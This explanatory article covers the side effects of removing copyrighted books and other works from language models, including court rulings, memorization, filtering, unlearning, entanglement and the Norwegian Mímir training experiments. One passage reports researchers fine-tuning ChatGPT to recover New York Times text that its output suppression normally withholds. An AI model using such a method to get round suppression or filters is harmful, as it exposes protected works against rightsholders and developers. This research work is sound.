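# Side effects of removing copyrighted works from AI models

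## How copyrighted works get into AI models and how they are removed

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are trained on enormous collections of text. Much of that text is under copyright, including novels, news articles and fan fiction. To remove a copyrighted work, a developer can leave it out of the training data or alter the finished model so that it no longer reproduces the work or retains information about it. With either method, the model may also lose general knowledge contained in the work, familiarity with a culture's stories and characters, and perhaps some skill at reasoning. How much it loses depends partly on how such works get into the model.

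### How a model learns from text

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Judge Vince Chhabria described the process in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), a copyright ruling from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The training software removes a word from a passage and has the model predict it. It then adjusts the model according to whether the prediction was right, and repeats this billions or trillions of times with other text. Chatbot models normally learn to predict the next word in a passage.

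Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks that the software converts into numbers. At each position in a text the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. For a text of N tokens, x₁ to x_N, training lowers the average

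L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

Researchers often report perplexity, e^L, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

The finished model contains statistical relationships learned from the training data, not a library of files. As Lemley and Cooper (2026) explain in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, the model's weights store these relationships, and the model generates text from them, often with an element of chance. After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, for instance to make it follow instructions.

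What a model can do therefore depends on what was in the collection. Chhabria gave the example of an image generator whose training data contained only one bridge, the Golden Gate. It would probably draw an orange-red suspension bridge when asked for a bridge. A Meta witness in the same case said that a model trained only on social media posts would be poor at writing computer code. Both examples involve the absence of a whole kind of material, which differs from removing one novel, or even a hundred thousand, from a collection that also holds a large part of the public web.

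### Where the text comes from

Meta took roughly two-thirds of the text for its first two Llama models from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's free archive of web pages. The rest came from sites and databases such as Wikipedia and the code repository GitHub, and from two book collections, Project Gutenberg and Books3. Meta's staff especially wanted more books, which an expert witness for the company described as "long but consistent". A novel keeps one style and a coherent structure for hundreds of pages, which helps a model learn to handle long passages, and its grammar is usually better than that of web text. Meta discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. It found that individual authors, rather than their publishers, generally held the rights, and in spring 2023 it decided to train on books from Library Genesis, a "shadow library" that offers pirated copies for free.

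Anthropic, the developer of Claude, also started with pirated books, downloading more than seven million copies. Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025) in Bartz v. Anthropic. The company later bought millions of print books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. Its engineers chose subsets of this library for training and compared the results of using more, fewer or different books.

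Alsup also wrote that Anthropic could have trained its models without such books, or without any books at all, but would have had to spend more on staff writers to produce good examples, engineers to improve bad ones, and energy for extra training. On this view, the main effect of leaving books out is a higher development cost. However, this is a judge's reading of the evidence before him, and he was describing a developer free to replace the books with material of similar quality.

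A developer that never copies the file of a novel will still collect much of the novel's content from other texts. Alsup noted that Anthropic may have copied portions of the plaintiffs' books along with book reviews, academic papers and blog posts. A famous novel has a plot summary on Wikipedia, chapter-by-chapter study guides, lists of quotations, and often a fan wiki with articles on even minor characters. A crawler, the software that collects web pages, may find a news article on the newspaper's own site and again on sites that syndicate, quote or rewrite it, which limits what a publisher achieves by blocking crawlers from its own site. Most fan fiction is first published on the open web, and it repeats the names, settings and backstories of the works it builds on.

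Substitute text is other text that contains the same information as a removed work, such as reviews, summaries, quotations and fan wikis. A bestseller has much more of it than an obscure novel, which may have only a publisher's blurb and two customer reviews.

### Books3

Books3 is the collection that appears most often in research on this subject. Shawn Presser, an independent developer, assembled it in 2020 from ebooks on Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site. OpenAI had trained its GPT-3 model on book collections that it did not release, and Presser wanted people outside the large companies to have something comparable. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, included Books3 in the Pile, a public collection of training text. Alsup put the size of Books3 at 196,640 books and found that Ben Mann, an Anthropic cofounder, downloaded it in early 2021 knowing that the copies were pirated.

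In August 2023 The Eye, the site that hosted the file, took it down after a demand from Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group. Many people had copies by then, and the takedown did not change models already trained on the books. The list of titles has since helped researchers compare how much information deployed models contain about books inside and outside the collection.

### The legal position in late 2026

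Lemley and Cooper count more than one hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI and copyright. Two June 2025 rulings concerned books. In Bartz, Judge Alsup held that training on books was fair use, which excuses some unlicensed copying, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not. In Kadrey, Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta because the thirteen authors who sued had presented no evidence that its models would dilute the market for their books. He added that unlicensed training would be illegal in many circumstances.

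Anthropic settled the *Bartz* lawsuit for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval on July 20, 2026, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). On September 29, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used notes from the legal database Westlaw to train a competing, non-generative search engine. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that this was not fair use.

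None of these outcomes requires anyone to retrain or delete a model, or to make it unlearn works. National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) reports that Anthropic must destroy the pirated files and copies originating from them. Anthropic says it trained no commercially released model on them. The Kadrey authors never sought a preliminary injunction to force retraining. The Third Circuit ruled only on originality and fair use.

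A Munich court has gone further on principle. It held that a music generator's memorization of songs is itself copying, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA* describes a ban on outputs closely imitating six songs. Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to find a copy inside a model only where extracting the work is straightforward. (Lemley formerly represented Anthropic and Meta.)

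### Wording, facts and style

An author who wants a novel removed from a model may want the model to stop reproducing the book's sentences, retain no information about its plot and characters, or stop writing in its style. Copyright protects the wording: as Chhabria put it in Kadrey, the law covers expression but not ideas or style. It does not cover facts either. A single sentence can combine protected wording with unprotected content. In the ROSS appeal, Montgomery-Reeves held that Westlaw's short notes on points of law were original enough for copyright, although the judicial opinions they describe are not under copyright.

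Fiction complicates this because the "facts" of a novel are its author's inventions. A reviewer may say who dies in the last chapter, but in 1998 another American appeals court held that a book of trivia questions about the television comedy *Seinfeld* infringed copyright, because each answer was a piece of the writers' creative work. Courts have also protected some distinctive characters. Copyright clearly covers a novel's wording and not its style, but it is less clear how far it covers the details of an invented world that a model has learned.

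The side effects depend a good deal on what the developer is trying to remove. A developer that wants only to prevent word-for-word copying can, in principle, leave the model able to discuss the book. Making the model ignorant of the book also requires removing what it learned from encyclopedias and reviews, and that knowledge may be hard to separate from what the model knows about related subjects.

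Verbatim memorization is a model's ability to reproduce passages of a training text word for word. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes what the weights encode from extraction, which is what a user can get the model to output. Some memorized text is hard to extract. The usual standard of proof for memorization is a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Shorter matches can be common phrases or come from the prompt. For example, a chatbot given the first line of *Harry Potter* and told to repeat it will do so even if it never trained on the book.

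Results can change greatly with the minimum length counted as a match. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. It counted matches as short as five words and pooled them over 100 attempts at each excerpt, so a book of 300 excerpts yielded 30,000 outputs to search. Cooper accepts that the paper's longest matches, some of them hundreds of words, are genuine, but objects to the coverage figure. The objection seems right, since ordinary English will produce many five-word matches by chance in that much text.

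Memorization also varies widely from book to book. Cooper and colleagues extracted nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* novel from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. In the *Kadrey* lawsuit, Meta's expert could not get any Llama model to produce more than 50 tokens from the plaintiffs' books, and the plaintiffs' own expert reached 50 tokens in 60% of tests with the model most prone to reproducing them. Yet Meta had downloaded at least 666 copies of the plaintiffs' books. The difference is likely due in part to repetition, since models memorize a passage more readily the more often it appears in the training data.

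Another is that Meta had trained its models not to output memorized text, and such training can hide a text without removing it. Cooper describes an experiment in which Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service, which let them recover pieces of *New York Times* articles that the model would not ordinarily produce. Anthropic relies partly on separate software that screens what users type and what Claude answers. This software doesn't change the model's weights, so it removes neither knowledge nor copyrighted works from the model.

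### Filtering and unlearning

Filtering means leaving chosen works out of a model's training data. In the process that Alsup describes, engineers copy selected books into a working set, clean out headers and page numbers, and convert the result into tokens. At the cleaning step, Anthropic could delete a duplicate, a single book or a whole category. Deletion is easy once the developer knows where the copies are, but quotations scattered over millions of web pages are much harder to find. The developer must also decide whether to replace the missing works with other text or train on less.

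Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not trained on chosen works. The forget set contains the works to remove, and the retain set contains material the model should still know. For *Harry Potter*, the forget set might be the seven novels, and the retain set might be other fantasy novels and a sample of encyclopedia articles. Most procedures use some form of further training to make the model less likely to produce the text in the forget set, while trying to maintain its performance on the retain set.

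The standard for correct removal is a retrained reference model, trained in the same way as the original but without the forget set. A reference model that never trained on the *Harry Potter* novels would still learn who Hermione Granger is from Wikipedia and fan sites. An unlearned model that cannot answer that question has therefore lost information that the reference model would have, even if the owner of the novels is satisfied.

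With a reference model to hand, researchers can say where a loss came from. Collateral loss is any loss of knowledge or ability that the removal was not meant to cause, and it has two parts. The loss from missing data is the part that the retrained reference model would also show. The damage from the procedure appears in the unlearned model but not in the reference. If S is the score on some test of general ability, then

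S(original) − S(unlearned) = [S(original) − S(reference)] + [S(reference) − S(unlearned)],

where the first bracket is the loss from missing data and the second is the damage from the procedure. Suppose the original model scores 70, the reference 69 and the unlearned model 64. The total loss is six points, but the absence of the books accounts for only one of them. The other five come from the way the developer removed them, and a better procedure might avoid them.

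Filtering causes no damage of this second kind, because a model trained on filtered data is itself the retrained reference model. But every change to the list of excluded works requires a new pretraining run, which is expensive. That expense is why developers are interested in unlearning. It is also why researchers can seldom compare a large commercial model that has undergone unlearning with a proper reference, so they mostly work with small models. Even with small models, two training runs on the same data can differ slightly by chance, so a gap of half a point between an original model and a reference may be due to chance alone.

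### What the common benchmarks ask

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for scoring and comparing models. Five multiple-choice benchmarks, all from 2018 to 2020, appear often in studies of removal. Testers usually have the model assign a probability to each answer and count the most probable one as its choice. The sample items below are shortened.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Sample item | Score from guessing |
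|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) | School, university and professional knowledge in 57 subjects | Why do governments regulate monopolies? Correct: consumers lose out through higher prices and lower output. | 25% |
| ARC (AI2 Reasoning Challenge) | School science, in an easy set and a harder "challenge" set | George rubs his hands to warm them. Which surface makes the most heat: dry palms, or palms covered with water, oil or lotion? Correct: dry palms. | About 25% |
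| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation of an everyday scene | A woman is outside with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath. What comes next? Correct: she gets the dog wet, and it runs off again. | 25% |
| PIQA (Physical Interaction Question Answering) | Practical knowledge of objects | How do you lift out an egg yolk with a plastic bottle? Correct: squeeze the bottle, press it to the yolk and release. Wrong: press and keep pushing. | 50% |
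| CommonsenseQA | Everyday associations between things | Where on a river can you hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day? Correct: at a waterfall. | 20% |

The last column matters when comparing results because a score of 55% is close to guessing on PIQA but well above it on CommonsenseQA. The strongest current models score near the maximum on these tests, but most removal experiments use much smaller models, whose scores still have room to rise or fall.

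The benchmark questions lean heavily towards science, school subjects and everyday common sense. MMLU has subjects for virology, accounting and world religions but none for literature or film, although its "miscellaneous" category includes some trivia. A model could forget many novels and still correctly answer a question about why rubbing dry palms together produces the most heat.

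## Why removal might cost little or much

According to the ruling of the US District Court for the Northern District of California in the *Kadrey* lawsuit, a Meta employee wrote that the "best resources we can think of are definitely books". Meta's lawyers, however, argued that none of the plaintiffs' books had any economic value individually as training data. Futurism's *Book Worms* reports that they relied on an expert witness, who said that a single book changed a model's benchmark performance by less than 0.06% and considered this no different from noise. Both views could be right, because a large group of books can matter even if no single book does.

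### The value of a set of works

Let D be a model's training data, S a set of works within it, and U a model's score on a chosen test. The value of S is then

V(S) = U(model trained on D) − U(model trained on D without S).

This is the loss from missing data for any set of works and any test. The loss depends heavily on the test. Removing a detective novel might not change a model's MMLU score but might lower its score on a quiz about the plot by forty points.

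The value of a group of works isn't always the sum of their separate values. Suppose two local newspapers report who won a mayoral election, and no other text in D mentions it. If a developer deletes only one article, the model may still learn the result from the other, so each article has a value of zero. If the developer deletes both, the model won't learn the result.

The expert's figure for one book is a poor guide to the effect of Books3 as a whole. If each of its 196,640 books added 0.06%, together they would add about 11,800%, which is absurd. If each added a thousandth of that, the total would still be about 12%, yet no benchmark could detect the effect of any one book. The figure also comes from evidence a company offered in its own defence.

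V(S) can be negative, meaning that the model does better without the works. Both sides in *Kadrey* agreed that language models improve with more high-quality text, but a developer usually has a fixed computing budget, so every token of a romance novel takes the place of a token of something else. Replacing the romances with textbooks will probably raise the model's score on a school science test. Removing duplicates or badly scanned books could help for the same reason.

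When a developer uses unlearning instead of retraining, the total loss is V(S) plus the damage from the procedure. A negative V(S) can hide some of this damage. If the original model scores 70, the retrained one 71 and the unlearned one 68, the total loss is two points, but the procedure did three points of damage. The measured damage can also be negative, since an unlearned model may beat the retrained one on a quiz about the removed novels because the unlearning did not work.

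### Small shares and surviving copies

Removing a book may weaken a model only slightly, partly because each book is such a small share of the training data. Even in a collection of 33.6 billion tokens, which is small by commercial standards, a 100,000-word novel (about 135,000 tokens) makes up only 0.0004% of the text. But developers can give books more weight than their length suggests. The literary scholar Elkins (2026) points out in *Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction?* that OpenAI drew 8% of GPT-3's training text from each of two undisclosed book collections, even though both were far smaller than its Common Crawl data.

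Second, text that can substitute for a work remains after the work is removed. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested a strict version of this idea in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They pretrained models of four sizes, with up to 2.8 billion weights, on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then collected 50-token passages that each model had memorized, meaning that it produced the last 25 tokens exactly when given the first 25. The model with 1.6 billion weights had memorized 151,598 of them. The researchers deleted every exact copy of these passages from the data and trained new models from scratch. The new models could still complete up to 40% of the deleted passages.

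Liu and colleagues chose a few of the surviving passages at random, searched the original data for similar text, and found a near-duplicate of each one. Other surviving passages followed an obvious pattern, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no sign that a model had composed a deleted passage in a more creative way.

A stricter filter worked better but discarded roughly 31% of the training data, compared with 0.05% for exact matching. It deleted any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a memorized passage, and the new model completed only about 1% of the passages. Filtering out a single novel this way would discard less data, because one novel contains far fewer five-token sequences than 150,000 assorted passages, but filtering out a whole library could discard more.

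The experiment leaves open what happens to novels. The surviving passages that Liu and colleagues print are mostly web boilerplate, such as plant catalogue entries, pages about the history of surnames and the citation formats of online study guides. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the experiment on another model, OLMo-2-1B, and also reports that the memorized texts include many software licences and other boilerplate. Unlike boilerplate, page 200 of a novel has few near-duplicates apart from pirated copies. But a novel's plot would probably survive deletion more easily than its wording, because a paraphrase keeps the facts and changes the sentences.

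In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 distorted versions of a short text that was too recent for them to have seen. When the researchers replaced about half the tokens with random ones, in different places each time, even a small model learned to reproduce the original text. When they instead supplied separate fragments of 25 tokens surrounded by random tokens, the models mostly failed. This suggests that a model could relearn a removed novel's wording from a badly transcribed copy, but might well not from short quotations scattered over the web.

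Image generators can also draw a copyrighted character without being trained on unlicensed images of it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. Its training set had no unlicensed images of Mickey Mouse, but it did include people's holiday photographs from places like Disney World. The model draws a recognizable Mickey Mouse when asked for one.

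### An invented example

As an example with made-up numbers, suppose that a famous novel has 400 web pages about it and an obscure novel has two. A quiz has 100 factual questions about each novel. Each web page has a 5% chance of mentioning any given fact, and the novel itself mentions every fact once. Suppose also that a model learns a fact from a single mention and never guesses.

| Novel | Web pages about it | Correct answers with the novel in the data | Correct answers without it | Value of the novel on the quiz |
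|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 400 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Obscure | 2 | 100 | About 10 | About 90 |

If each page about a novel independently has a 5% chance of mentioning a given fact from it, the chance that at least one of n pages mentions the fact is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. This is almost exactly 1 for the famous novel, which has 400 pages about it, and 0.0975 for the obscure one, which has two. Removing the famous novel from the training data would therefore barely change the model's score on a quiz about that novel, while removing the obscure one would eliminate nearly all of the model's score on its quiz.

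A real model usually has to be trained on more than one mention of a fact to learn it. If it needs five, it never learns the obscure novel's facts, because the novel and its two web pages supply at most three mentions of each, so deleting the novel loses nothing. The famous novel's facts still get more than enough mentions elsewhere. The loss is now greatest for a moderately popular book. If 80 web pages discuss the book, about 20 of its 100 facts get exactly four mentions elsewhere, and the model learns those facts only if the book itself is included. Studies of how deployed models answer questions about popular and obscure books offer evidence on which assumption is closer to the truth.

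### When a whole genre goes

The substitution argument is weakest when a developer removes many similar works at once. If the developer removes one spy novel, thousands of others still contain examples of the genre's dialogue and suspense. If the developer removes them all, reviews and plot summaries remain, but these cover the events and contain very little of the prose. A wiki article may mention that a character lied to her brother, but it usually won't include the four-page conversation in which she did it.

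Judge Chhabria made a related point in *Kadrey* when he compared Llama with Google Books, a searchable database of scanned books. The database would work equally well if the books were gibberish, because it only has to find matching words. A language model learns from word choice, word order and grammar, so it needs well-written text. A summary that supplies a book's facts therefore cannot replace several hundred pages of good prose.

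Other good prose might replace modern fiction in a model's training data. Histories and biographies are also long and consistent, and the copyright on many older novels has expired. The harm from removing modern fiction therefore depends on whether that fiction contains something these other texts lack.

### What fiction might contain that other text lacks

Elkins argues that removing fiction may make models worse. She starts from what she calls the "AI-Fiction Paradox": developers have accepted large costs and legal risks to get modern books, including fiction, yet their models still struggle to write a good long novel. She suggests developers want these books because fiction contains a higher concentration of certain patterns of human thought and behaviour than most other text.

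One of these is how motives lead to actions. Many kinds of nonfiction report what people did and what came of it. A novel often follows a character from a feeling to a decision, its social consequences, and the new feelings that result. It also shows people changing their minds, while nonfiction more often gives the conclusion after the inquiry is over. In *Pride and Prejudice*, the reader follows each step as Elizabeth Bennet misjudges Darcy, reads his letter and gradually revises her opinion.

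Novels also depict social networks in which everyone has only part of the information. In Proust's novel about Parisian high society, characters marry, die, disappear and change in status over thousands of pages. To understand a party scene, the reader may need to know who is related to whom, how this has changed and which guests don't know about the changes. A biography, by contrast, tends to favour one person's point of view.

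Fiction also contains indirect speech, in which people don't say what they mean. Elkins mentions Hemingway, whose characters often talk this way. Much ordinary text records only what someone says, but fiction can also include what a character is thinking, so a model trained on it gets examples of both.

Court records show that Meta valued large book collections and knew that using them was risky. It is also fairly clear that fiction was a substantial part of these collections, since the journalist Alex Reisner estimates that about a third of Books3, or some 60,000 books, is fiction. The rest of Elkins's explanation is conjecture. She calls it a "hunch" that the gains from books were large enough to justify the risk, and says only that fiction "may" concentrate these patterns. She acknowledges that diplomatic letters contain subtext, that scientific papers document the correction of errors,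 that ethnographies describe complex societies, and that the litigation record does not show whether fiction, rather than books in general, improved any model.

Her benchmark evidence is indirect. On NoCha, a 2024 test of whether models can check claims about novels, models averaged 59.8% accuracy when a single sentence was enough to check the claim and 41.6% when they had to reason about the whole book. This fits the idea that understanding novels requires an unusual kind of reasoning. It doesn't show that models learn such reasoning from novels, because the test did not compare models trained with and without them.

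The paradox is a problem for the argument. If models trained on thousands of novels still handle long plots badly, they may not have learned much of what Elkins thinks fiction offers, and so would lose little without it. A defender could reply that models learn enough from fiction to follow a conversation or infer a motive, even if they can't plan a novel. That seems plausible, but it needs testing, and comparing models trained with and without novels would be a more direct way to do that.

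Another problem is that many of Elkins's best examples come from old books. Jane Austen's novels are in the public domain, so a developer that removes copyrighted works can keep them. Elkins concedes that Austen and Proust predate the books at issue, but suggests that older fiction may not fully replace modern fiction because its emotional language and social assumptions have dated. *Robinson Crusoe*, for instance, often describes feelings in terms of Christian belief, in ways that many readers today would find unfamiliar. On this narrower argument, a model trained without copyrighted fiction would still have examples of motives, secrets and misunderstandings, but fewer from the modern world.

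### Removing information and suppressing output

The losses described so far all come from missing data. Altering a finished model can also damage it, and the kind of damage depends on what the procedure does. Bogen and colleagues distinguish two aims that people often conflate as "unlearning". Removal eliminates the influence of chosen training data on a model's weights. Suppression makes the model, or the product built around it, less likely to output certain content.

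Retraining a model without the copyrighted works removes them. Most unlearning methods for generative models aim to suppress the information and do not guarantee that it has left the weights. Filters like Anthropic's are also a form of suppression.

Suppressing a model's output may leave the information in the model, as the *New York Times* articles recovered from ChatGPT showed. Liu and colleagues found with their deleted passages that even a retrained model may still produce what its developer wanted to remove, so a developer that wants a model never to output a passage can't rely on retraining alone.

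A filter avoids the damage that further training can do to a model's other knowledge, but it can block legitimate answers. Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter strict enough to stop infringing pictures of Spider-Man would probably also stop parodies, which the law may allow, and pictures of other superheroes in similar colours. The filter also has to recognize Spider-Man, so the product still contains information about him.

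All of these methods require someone to decide what belongs in S, which is difficult for a character or an invented world. If a developer deletes every copyrighted image of Spider-Man it can find but leaves the photographs of people in Halloween costumes, the model may still draw him. Deleting everything to do with comic books, spiders and red-and-blue clothing might work, but the model would also lose much that nobody wanted to remove. The same retraining procedure can therefore have a small or a large side effect, depending on what the developer includes in S.

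### Why unlearning can damage related knowledge

A model stores different facts in overlapping sets of weights. The weights that help it predict a sentence about Hermione Granger probably also help it predict sentences about other schoolgirls, other witches and other British children's books. Researchers call this overlap entanglement.

The simplest unlearning methods reverse ordinary training and adjust the weights so that the loss L on the forget set goes up. Let g_f be the gradient of that loss, which is the direction of change in the weights that raises it fastest, and let g_r be the gradient of the loss on some other text. After a small step of size η along g_f, the loss on the other text changes by approximately

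ΔL_r ≈ η (g_r · g_f).

If the two texts depend on entirely separate weights, the product is zero and removing one doesn't affect the model's performance on the other. If the same changes make the model worse at both, the product is positive. Training on the retain set during removal mainly protects what that set contains. A retrained reference model does not have this problem because it learns the shared material from the remaining texts.

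Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested this explanation directly in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six small models, each with 254 million weights, on English Wikipedia. They used a technique that confines what a model learns from biology articles to a small group of weights, and varied how much of each model's training used it, from none to all. The models therefore ranged from fully entangled to much less entangled. They then used three unlearning methods to make each model worse at predicting biology articles, while trying to preserve its performance on unrelated articles.

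The researchers compared the models at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which raises perplexity by about half. Under two of the methods, the least entangled models' performance on unrelated articles fell about a quarter as much as the ordinary model's. Under the third, the ordinary model's performance fell only about 1.3 times as much as theirs, and the difference was within the range of error. Performance fell more on articles about neighbouring subjects, such as medicine and chemistry, than on unrelated ones. The retain set did not include these neighbouring subjects.

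Because the data and the unlearning methods were the same for all six models, this is good evidence that entanglement causes some of the damage. However, as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge, the special training may have changed other properties of the models too. Results for biology articles in a small model also may not hold for novels in a large one. The damage also depended heavily on the unlearning method. Losses on unrelated articles were on a scale about a hundred times smaller under RMU, which disrupts the model's internal activity when it processes the forget set, than under WDR, which pushes the weights away from their original values.

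To distinguish removing knowledge from damaging the model, Wybitul and colleagues also trained a model without the biology articles. They stopped each unlearning run soon after the unlearned model's loss on biology exceeded that of the model trained without the articles. They reason that any further increase means the unlearned model is deteriorating rather than losing more biology knowledge.

*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) reports similar damage in image generators. A horse in a field and a donkey in a field share much of their context, and the model's internal patterns for them overlap. Erasing one concept damages others in proportion to how entangled they are with it and how strongly the developer erases it.

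*PreUnlearn* (2026) studies how to predict in advance which knowledge unlearning puts at risk, both in the same field as the forget set and far from it. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025), a simple statistical model used the connections between facts to predict, before any unlearning, what an unlearned model would get right or make up. Its best score was 0.834, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Well-connected facts were harder to remove with one unlearning method, but with another they were the ones the model forgot most.

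## Training with and without books and novels

To directly measure the loss from missing data, researchers train two models the same way, one with the works and one without, and compare their scores. Each comparison takes at least two training runs, so few exist for books and even fewer for fiction.

Longpre and colleagues ran some of the earlier experiments on training with and without books for *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023). They pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion weights each on collections that differed in age, filtering and sources, and concluded that including varied sources, such as books and web pages, was broadly beneficial. They did not separate novels from other books, but a Norwegian project did so a year later with larger models.

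### The Mímir project

In November 2023 an organization of Norwegian rightsholders asked the government to compensate its members for the use of their works in training AI. The government told the National Library of Norway to find out how much such works contribute to a model. The library and two universities had six months to collect the text, train the models and build the tests, and they published the results in *The Mímir Project* (2024).

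The researchers assembled a base collection of 40 billion words from sources such as Wikipedia and web crawls. An extended collection added books and newspapers controlled by publishers, for a total of 82 billion words. The base collection also included copyrighted text, because most blog posts and other web pages are protected. It could therefore still contain reviews and summaries of the books left out. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, the conference paper on the project by de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, describes its subject more exactly than its title does, as "publisher-controlled copyrighted corpora".

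The project trained four core models, each with 7 billion weights. It trained two from scratch, one on each collection. It trained the other two starting from the weights of Mistral 7B, a model from the French company Mistral, again one on each collection. All four trained for 64,000 steps of about 2.5 million words each.

To find out which material mattered, the researchers then made nine more versions of the base model trained from scratch. They trained each version for another 10,000 steps on a different subset of the protected works, such as newspapers, nonfiction or translated books. They tested the models on 28 tasks grouped into nine skills, including reading comprehension, world knowledge, commonsense reasoning, translation and command of Norwegian. For each task, they kept each model's best result across several question wordings and numbers of worked examples.

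| Text added to the base collection | Words in that text (billions) | Average change from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the extended collection | 42.0 | +6.73% |
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | 20.3 | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | 9.0 | +6.37% |
| Untranslated books and newspapers | 22.4 | +5.51% |
| Nonfiction books | 12.4 | +3.22% |
| Fiction books | 5.3 | −1.40% |

The changes are relative to the base model's scores, so a gain of 6.73% would raise a score of 40 to about 42.7. Fiction was the only subset that lowered the average. Of the two models trained from scratch, the extended one ranked higher in all nine skills. Fine-tuning the core models on 5,000 instructions raised all their scores by similar amounts, so the advantage from pretraining remained in models that behave more like chatbots.

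The first row comes closest to measuring what a developer loses by leaving out published books and newspapers, but it probably overstates the loss. Each model trained on about 160 billion words over 64,000 steps, which is about four passes through the base collection and two through the extended one. Some of the extended model's advantage may therefore come from having more varied text, regardless of who owned it. The protected books and newspapers also account for only about 26 billion of the 42 billion added words. The other 16 billion probably include text in foreign languages, since the researchers balanced the languages within each collection. A cleaner comparison would have added 42 billion words of free-to-use text to the base model's collection.

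That much extra text would be hard to find in Norwegian. Protected books and newspapers made up nearly a third of the extended collection, a much larger share than books and newspapers usually have in English training data. Developers of English-language models also have far more web text to replace them with, so removing them might well harm those models less.

Training on newspapers worked well partly because some of the tests resembled newspaper work, such as summarizing news articles and writing headlines for *VG*, a newspaper whose owner, Schibsted, also supplied text to the project. Newspapers alone gave almost the same gain as newspapers and nonfiction books together, although nonfiction books alone gave a gain of 3.22%. The extra training was the same length in each case, so adding books meant training on less news.

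### The result for fiction

The version trained on fiction produced the most varied text but scored lowest for grammar and punctuation. The researchers named this the "Jon Fosse paradox", after the Norwegian novelist and Nobel laureate whose sentences can run for pages without a full stop. One of the language tests checks whether a model follows Norwegian punctuation rules. Novelists often break such rules on purpose, so a model trained on five billion words of novels may do worse on this test because it has learned to write like them.

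The other tests were also unlikely to show any benefit from training on fiction. The code page for *mimir-evaluation-suite*, from the National Library of Norway's AI laboratory, NbAiLab, lists tasks such as judging whether reviews are positive, answering questions about short passages, correcting grammar, translating sentences and avoiding common misconceptions. None of these requires a model to follow a plot, explain a character's motives or write a story. The library acknowledges that it had no proper way to test creative ability in Norwegian, and that its tests may favour tasks with commercial value. NbAiLab now discourages people from using this version of the suite and directs them to an improved one.

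The result is harder to interpret because the fiction version had 10,000 more training steps than the base model the researchers compared it with, and no control model spent those steps on more of the base collection. The project's 17 models were the four core models, their four fine-tuned versions and nine subset versions, so none was a control or a repeat run. Fiction did more harm than the table indicates if another 10,000 steps on base text would have raised the average by 2%, but it helped slightly if those steps would have lowered the average by 2%. The 1.40% change could also be due to chance.

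Repetition alone probably doesn't explain the result for fiction. The fiction subset was small, so the model trained on it more than five times, compared with about twice for newspapers. But the subset of translated books was even smaller, at 4.7 billion words, and the model also trained on it more than five times, yet its average score didn't fall.

This model was also trained only on novels for its last 10,000 steps, whereas a developer considering whether to remove novels would normally be removing them from a mixture used throughout training. The model trained on the extended collection, which mixed the same novels with everything else, had the highest average in the table. The researchers considered removing one subset at a time from the extended collection and training a new model from scratch on the rest. That would have tested removal directly, but they estimated that comparing the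 two approaches would take about five times as much computing, and the project had already used 270,000 hours of processor time.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence that fiction harms a model, and better evidence that fiction adds little to the skills these tests cover, such as summarizing the news. It has still influenced policy. Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright protected material* (2026), on training Norwegian language models, cites Mímir as having established the "substantial value" of protected works. The results support that claim for newspapers and nonfiction, but not for novels.

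### Starting from an existing model

The choice of collection mattered much less for the two models that started from Mistral's weights. The extended version ranked higher in four skills, the base version in three, and they tied in two. The National Library of Norway calls the difference very small and says it still needs testing for statistical significance. Both models did better overall than the two trained from scratch.

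There are two likely reasons. First, Mistral 7B had already learned general skills from a large, mainly English collection of text, which left less for Norwegian books and newspapers to add. Second, Mistral's own training data may have included copyrighted books, in which case the "base" version had learned from such works before the Norwegian researchers began.

If the first explanation is right, a developer that removes books can largely make up for them with plenty of other text, even text in another language. If the second is right, the experiment is weak evidence about training without books, because both models had books in their training data. Nobody outside Mistral can check which is right, because the company has not disclosed what it trained the model on. For this reason, the library warns that these models are not fully auditable.

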